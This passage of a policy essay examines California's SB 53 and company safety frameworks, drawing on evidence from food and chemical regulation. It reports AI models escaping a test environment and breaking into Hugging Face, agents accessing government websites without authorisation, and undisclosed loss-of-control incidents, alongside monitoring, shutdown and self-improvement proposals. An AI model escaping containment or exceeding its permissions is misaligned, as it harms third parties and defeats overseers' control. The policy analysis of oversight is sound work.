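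The pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then introduced monitoring designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

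A second pause affected OpenAI's most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It came after the company disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI researchers.

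SB 53's fines are too small to explain these decisions. OpenAI's framework explains them only in part, because the company did not rate Astra Critical until 1 September, after the first pause. Self-interest probably explains more. A model that attacks other companies during testing is a serious problem for its developer, and researchers who are anxious about it can leave. For this kind of risk, the company's interests and the public's overlap considerably. The overlap may be smaller for risks that the company doesn't experience directly, such as a customer using a model to help design a weapon.

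The pauses are also hard for outsiders to interpret. Liu reports that some online commenters suspected a marketing exercise, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and that people outside OpenAI could hardly tell whether they were right. Investors were disappointed by the company's growth at the time, and this commercial pressure made a pause more costly but also gave sceptics a reason to suspect other motives.

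OpenAI's next steps could make such decisions easier to check. In late September it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this standard an "aspirational north star", but by November it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before public release. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI also published in November, names METR and three other organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

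Both companies' records support the model. Anthropic abandoned a promise that might have required a long and costly pause, while OpenAI accepted short pauses after incidents that had already harmed it. Neither case shows that a company would pause for months because its own framework required it while its rivals continued.

### Two attempts to score the companies

Two studies cover more companies. One assesses how demanding their frameworks are, and the other looks for evidence that they kept earlier promises.

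In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and gave wording such as "we may consider" a lower score than a firm commitment. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

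Low scores against a standard from much older industries are not surprising, and the researchers call their benchmark aspirational. But a company that copied the best practice any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Inexperience with AI risk therefore can't explain the whole shortfall.

The study has important limits. It assessed documents rather than conduct, and it recorded whether a framework described a process but did not judge whether the process would work. A company with good unpublished practices could therefore score badly. The scores also involve judgment, although two researchers checked the initial ratings for consistency. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers scored the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the commitment to pause.

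*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) examines whether companies did what they had promised. The researchers divided eight commitments, which 16 companies had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the full team settled the disagreements.

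The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% and Apple lowest with 13.3%, though Apple had signed later than the others and had less time to act. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights. This doesn't prove that their security was poor, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret.

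Some high scores also mean little. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them only because they made no models that produced either. Other commitments, such as a promise to protect children, were so vague that the researchers had to decide for themselves what would count as meeting them. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour.

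### Paper compliance

That last uncertainty matters for any law that relies on plans, because a company can satisfy a planning mandate by producing the required documents without changing what it does. This is called paper compliance, and it need not involve lying or breaking the law. In the model, the company spends as little as possible on planning and writes a plan that costs almost nothing to follow. It avoids P1 because it has a plan and P2 because it follows the plan.

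Coglianese and Lazer anticipated that firms might treat planning as "a paper exercise". They suggest that a regulator assess the effort that went into the plan, for example by checking whether the firm hired people with the right training and studied the causes of its hazards. This may be enough in scenario B, where a firm that has seriously studied a problem will act on what it finds. In scenario D, the regulator must also judge whether the plan fits the evidence and whether the firm carries it out, so the case for outside audits is stronger.

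Critics of meta-regulation argue more broadly that if the law concentrates on a company's internal processes, the company can avoid any real conflict between its own interests and society's, and so escape accountability. In a 2007 chapter, Parker replies that a law open to this criticism does not meet her criteria for meta-regulation. Those criteria require the law to recognise the rights of customers, employees, local communities and others whom the company affects, including rights to particular outcomes as well as fair procedures. She accepts that many government and business initiatives on corporate responsibility may not meet them.

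The reply succeeds partly by definition. It defends Parker's ideal against the criticism but does not defend actual laws. Her criteria are still useful for judging those laws, and by those criteria the critics have a good case against SB 53. The law lets the public read a developer's framework, but publication alone gives people outside the company no say in what the company promises.

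## Has regulation through company plans worked, and what does it demand of the regulator?

Paper compliance can defeat any rule that relies on plans, but it doesn't always. Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution have required plans since the 1990s, so there is some evidence of how much difference plans make. Most of this evidence only compares outcomes before and after a rule, so it can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of other changes. The research on toxic chemicals includes a stronger test.

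### Toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, fourteen American states began requiring factories to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tracked just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to see whether those under a planning law improved more than those in states without one. She measured the pounds of toxic chemicals each plant released, what it did to prevent pollution, and the number of chemicals it reported to the federal Toxics Release Inventory.

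Plants under the planning laws cut their releases by more, and were more likely to change their production so that it created less pollution in the first place. Using an earlier version of the research, Coglianese and Nash reported in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (2005) that these plants reduced toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) more than comparable plants elsewhere.

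Because Bennear compared changes in releases, a plant that had always been cleaner than its rivals would not distort the result. The comparison is less reliable if releases in the states that passed planning laws would have fallen faster anyway. An average difference also doesn't show whether plants kept improving after making the cheapest changes. Even so, the study is much better evidence than a simple fall in pollution after a law takes effect.

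Massachusetts credits TURA, its planning law, with at least part of a 41% fall in firms' use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and of an 87% fall in toxic emissions. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states without a comparable programme also cut emissions faster than the national average, so something else in the region may explain much of the fall in emissions. The neighbours' record is weaker evidence about what caused the fall in chemical use, which the plans were meant to achieve.

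TURA has some direct support. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they found through planning, although the law did not require them to. This fits TURA's assumption that firms will take up savings once they have looked for them, but the survey doesn't show how large the projects were.

Coglianese and Nash also describe weaker results from other attempts to improve environmental management, most of them outside regulation. A survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities compared those that had adopted a formal management system because a customer demanded it with those that had none. Managers at facilities with a system reported more progress on energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks, but the two groups did not differ significantly on other measures. A voluntary programme for metal finishers looked successful against a 1992 baseline,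 but many of the improvements came before the programme began in 1998. Water quality in Boston's Charles River improved after the EPA set a goal for the whole river, but researchers gave much of the credit to inspections and enforcement.

Coglianese and Nash conclude that these methods deserve wider use, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the "mainstay" of environmental protection. They also point out that firms whose managers care about the environment tend to perform better, and that these managers may be the ones who set up management systems. If the managers' attitude explains most of the better performance, forcing reluctant firms to adopt the systems will achieve less than the volunteers' record suggests. The same problem applies to AI, because the first companies to write safety frameworks did so voluntarily.

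### Food and chemical accidents

The figures for food are encouraging, but all are before-and-after comparisons. After the USDA introduced HACCP, its tests found *Salmonella* less often in poultry, beef, pork and turkey, by about 10% to 60% depending on the product. Between 1996 and 2001, the combined incidence of illness from the seven foodborne bacteria that federal health officials track fell by 23%. The USDA introduced its own limits on *Salmonella* at the same time as the plans, so even if the new rules caused a fall, the limits and testing might have contributed more than the plans did.

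Evidence on chemical accidents is the most relevant to AI, because both fields involve rare and severe events, but it is also the thinnest. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but OSHA's rule dates from 1992 and the EPA's from 1996, so half of that period came before either rule existed. Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that the rules improved safety practices, and support from both industry and unions. This is useful evidence about practices, but ten years of insurance data is too short a record to show whether the risk of another Bhopal changed.

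Compliance was poor even where results improved. In 2000 and 2001, the USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, slightly under 1% of those it inspected, and found significant violations of the HACCP rules in 44. The hazard analysis was incomplete in 42 of those plants. Three years after HACCP began, most fish processors still had plans that broke the FDA's rules.

Those reviews are hard to reconcile with the fall in *Salmonella*. Flawed plans may still have made plants cleaner, or the testing may have caused the fall. Either way, plants were failing at the hazard analysis, the part of the plan that draws most on what they know about their own operations, and the government had adopted plans in order to use that knowledge.

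### What the inspectors could judge

Part of the explanation lies with the agencies. The FDA could visit each fish processor only once a year, and it examined a single product line per visit. About half the time, that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. The agency depended on the firm's own records for the rest of the year. One critic of HACCP warned that firms had little reason not to falsify those records, especially without protection for whistleblowers.

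The USDA had inspectors in every meat plant at all times. They could check whether a plant was following its plan, but they generally lacked the expertise in microbes to tell whether the plan was any good. Officials in the USDA's two largest inspection offices said they would need up to five more years to review every plan in their areas, so a plant that improved its process might wait years for anyone to review its new plan.

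Even counting violations was difficult. Plants that lack a filter required by a technology-based rule have all committed the same violation, but breaches are hard to compare when each plant writes its own rules. The USDA also had no uniform criteria for identifying repeat offenders.

Better training would solve some of these problems, but it wouldn't reveal a hazard that a firm knows about and keeps out of its plan. The more the regulator relies on the firm's superior knowledge, the less able it is to notice what the firm has left out.

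### Four design choices, applied to AI

Coglianese and Lazer describe several choices that can reduce these problems, including how specific to make the criteria for a plan. Inspectors cannot enforce vague criteria consistently and may end up accepting whatever the firm prefers. But if the criteria are very detailed, firms lose the flexibility that made plans attractive. The FDA compromised by putting the detail in its non-binding guide, though firms may come to treat such guides as binding.

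SB 53's requirements are relatively vague. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft noted that the bill set no particular standards for plans and simply asked developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. A guide like the FDA's could describe what makes a threshold clear and what evidence should show that a safeguard works. It would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI argued that its own framework was ambiguous. California could also revise a guide more easily than a statute.

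Another choice is whether the regulator must approve a plan before the company uses it. Prior approval is most useful when nobody can state in advance what a good plan contains, and when firms might treat planning as paperwork. Both conditions hold for AI. Because there are so few developers, the cost of reviewing plans is a smaller obstacle than the delay. Developers revise their plans often, and slow approval would leave them working to outdated ones. Anthropic's policy, for example, went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. A regulator could limit the delay by requiring approval only for changes that weaken a commitment. Companies could then add safeguards at once, but could no longer drop a burdensome commitment just before it applied without approval.

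How often a regulator needs to inspect depends on what it is checking. An occasional visit is enough to confirm that a firm has bought a refrigerator, because the refrigerator will stay in place between visits. Checking that work surfaces are kept clean takes almost constant inspection, because staff may clean them only when an inspector is present. AI safeguards include both equipment and routine practices. An annual visit could confirm that a developer has installed secure hardware for its model weights, but it would reveal little about whether staff watch their models closely during tests, where several of the incidents of 2026 began. The embedded evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit are closer to the USDA's permanent inspectors. They are probably better qualified to judge a plan than the meat inspectors were, but they have no legal power to make a company change it.

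Governments can also leave inspection to private auditors. The EPA has tried this for its chemical accident rule, with auditors who included insurers' engineers. Specialists who visit many similar firms can become efficient, and they reduce the workload of the agency's own staff. However, an auditor whom the company chooses and pays adds a second conflict of interest to the company's own. The regulator then has to work out whether the company broke the rules and, if so, whether the auditor should have noticed.

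The small number of AI developers makes this conflict worse. An auditor with hundreds of clients loses little income if its strictness drives one away, but an auditor of frontier AI models may have only three or four clients. One remedy is for the state to assign the auditor and collect the fee from the developer. The state would still need some experts of its own to check the auditors' work.

### What California could not see

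California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was one of the most serious containment failures up to that time, but the state's position was that it fell below the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) describes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway.

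The state learned more by investigating. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singled the company out over a challenge every major lab had identified, and that its response had been extensive and transparent.

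No court has ruled on the allegations, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. But if the numbers are right, a regulator relying on public reports would have known about only roughly a third of the incidents. Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which allow him to seek court orders and the surrender of profits. Those remedies could matter far more to OpenAI than the penalty of $2,500 per violation. But a lawsuit comes after the event, and the state needs to know about near misses while a company can still change its plans.

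The public would not learn much from a lower threshold alone. According to the official digest of SB 53, published by CalMatters, incident reports and the summaries developers submit about risks from using their models internally are exempt from the state's public records law. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report might describe a security flaw that others could exploit. But by Parker's standard, the exemptions leave outsiders unable to contest how the company or the state responds.

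### Who checks the companies?

An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a later California Assembly analysis. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that begin to build an auditing profession. SB 813 sets up a framework for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

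Both laws are an indirect form of meta-regulation, because the state oversees the people who oversee the companies. They address the second conflict of interest directly, but a certified verifier helps only if developers are required to let one in. Two months later, Newsom's administration presented mandatory outside oversight as a new proposal.

That proposal was one of the recommendations released on 18 November and summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and release. Companies would report more incidents and write shutdown protocols for outsiders to verify. The state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement,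 in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

A bill announced in early December, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, addresses self-improvement in more detail. State senator Josh Becker introduced it with Bonta's support. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that leading developers can devote to AI that builds more capable successors, and would make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Each month, developers would publish how much computing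 power they devote to safety and to advancing their models' abilities, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest.

These proposals differ in whose judgement decides what is safe enough.

| Proposal | Who decides | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wider incident reporting | Company | Management-based |
| Shutdown protocols that outsiders verify | Company, subject to the check | Management-based |
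| Monthly reports on computing power | Company | Management-based |
| Baseline safety standards | State | Performance-based or technology-based, depending on the standard |
| Emergency shutdown orders | State | Direct order |
| Limits on self-improvement | State | Closest to technology-based |

Independent testing could belong in either group. If testers check whether a company has met the thresholds in its own framework, the system remains management-based. If they apply the state's baseline standards instead, the framework becomes one way of meeting a requirement the company did not write.

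### The case for keeping flexibility

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer (Ziosi 2026), argues for building on SB 53's existing approach. Its concern is that a government that acts too early may fix ineffective rules in place, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use the results to write better rules later.

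Ziosi and her co-authors want California to improve on the current law by making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, strengthening independent evaluation, and preparing for recursive self-improvement. They are close to Newsom's advisers on reporting and verification. They differ more over how much the state should prescribe before it has the evidence these would provide.

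It is reasonable to be cautious about fixed standards when nobody yet knows what they should be. A detailed rule for testing whether a model is misaligned could be obsolete within a year, and companies might stop looking for better tests once they passed the official one. The computing cap has a similar weakness, even with quarterly reviews. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but a developer that found a more efficient way to automate research could stay under the cap while its models improved faster. Officials would also have to decide which work counts as self-improvement, which would be hard, since even evaluators with access to Anthropic's private data could say only that its models had plausibly crossed the threshold for automated research.

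The argument for flexibility is a weaker objection to emergency shutdown powers, because an official can order a company to shut down a model without knowing the best way to build a safe one. But the official does need to know that something has gone wrong, and California had no right under SB 53 to a report of the July 2026 breach.
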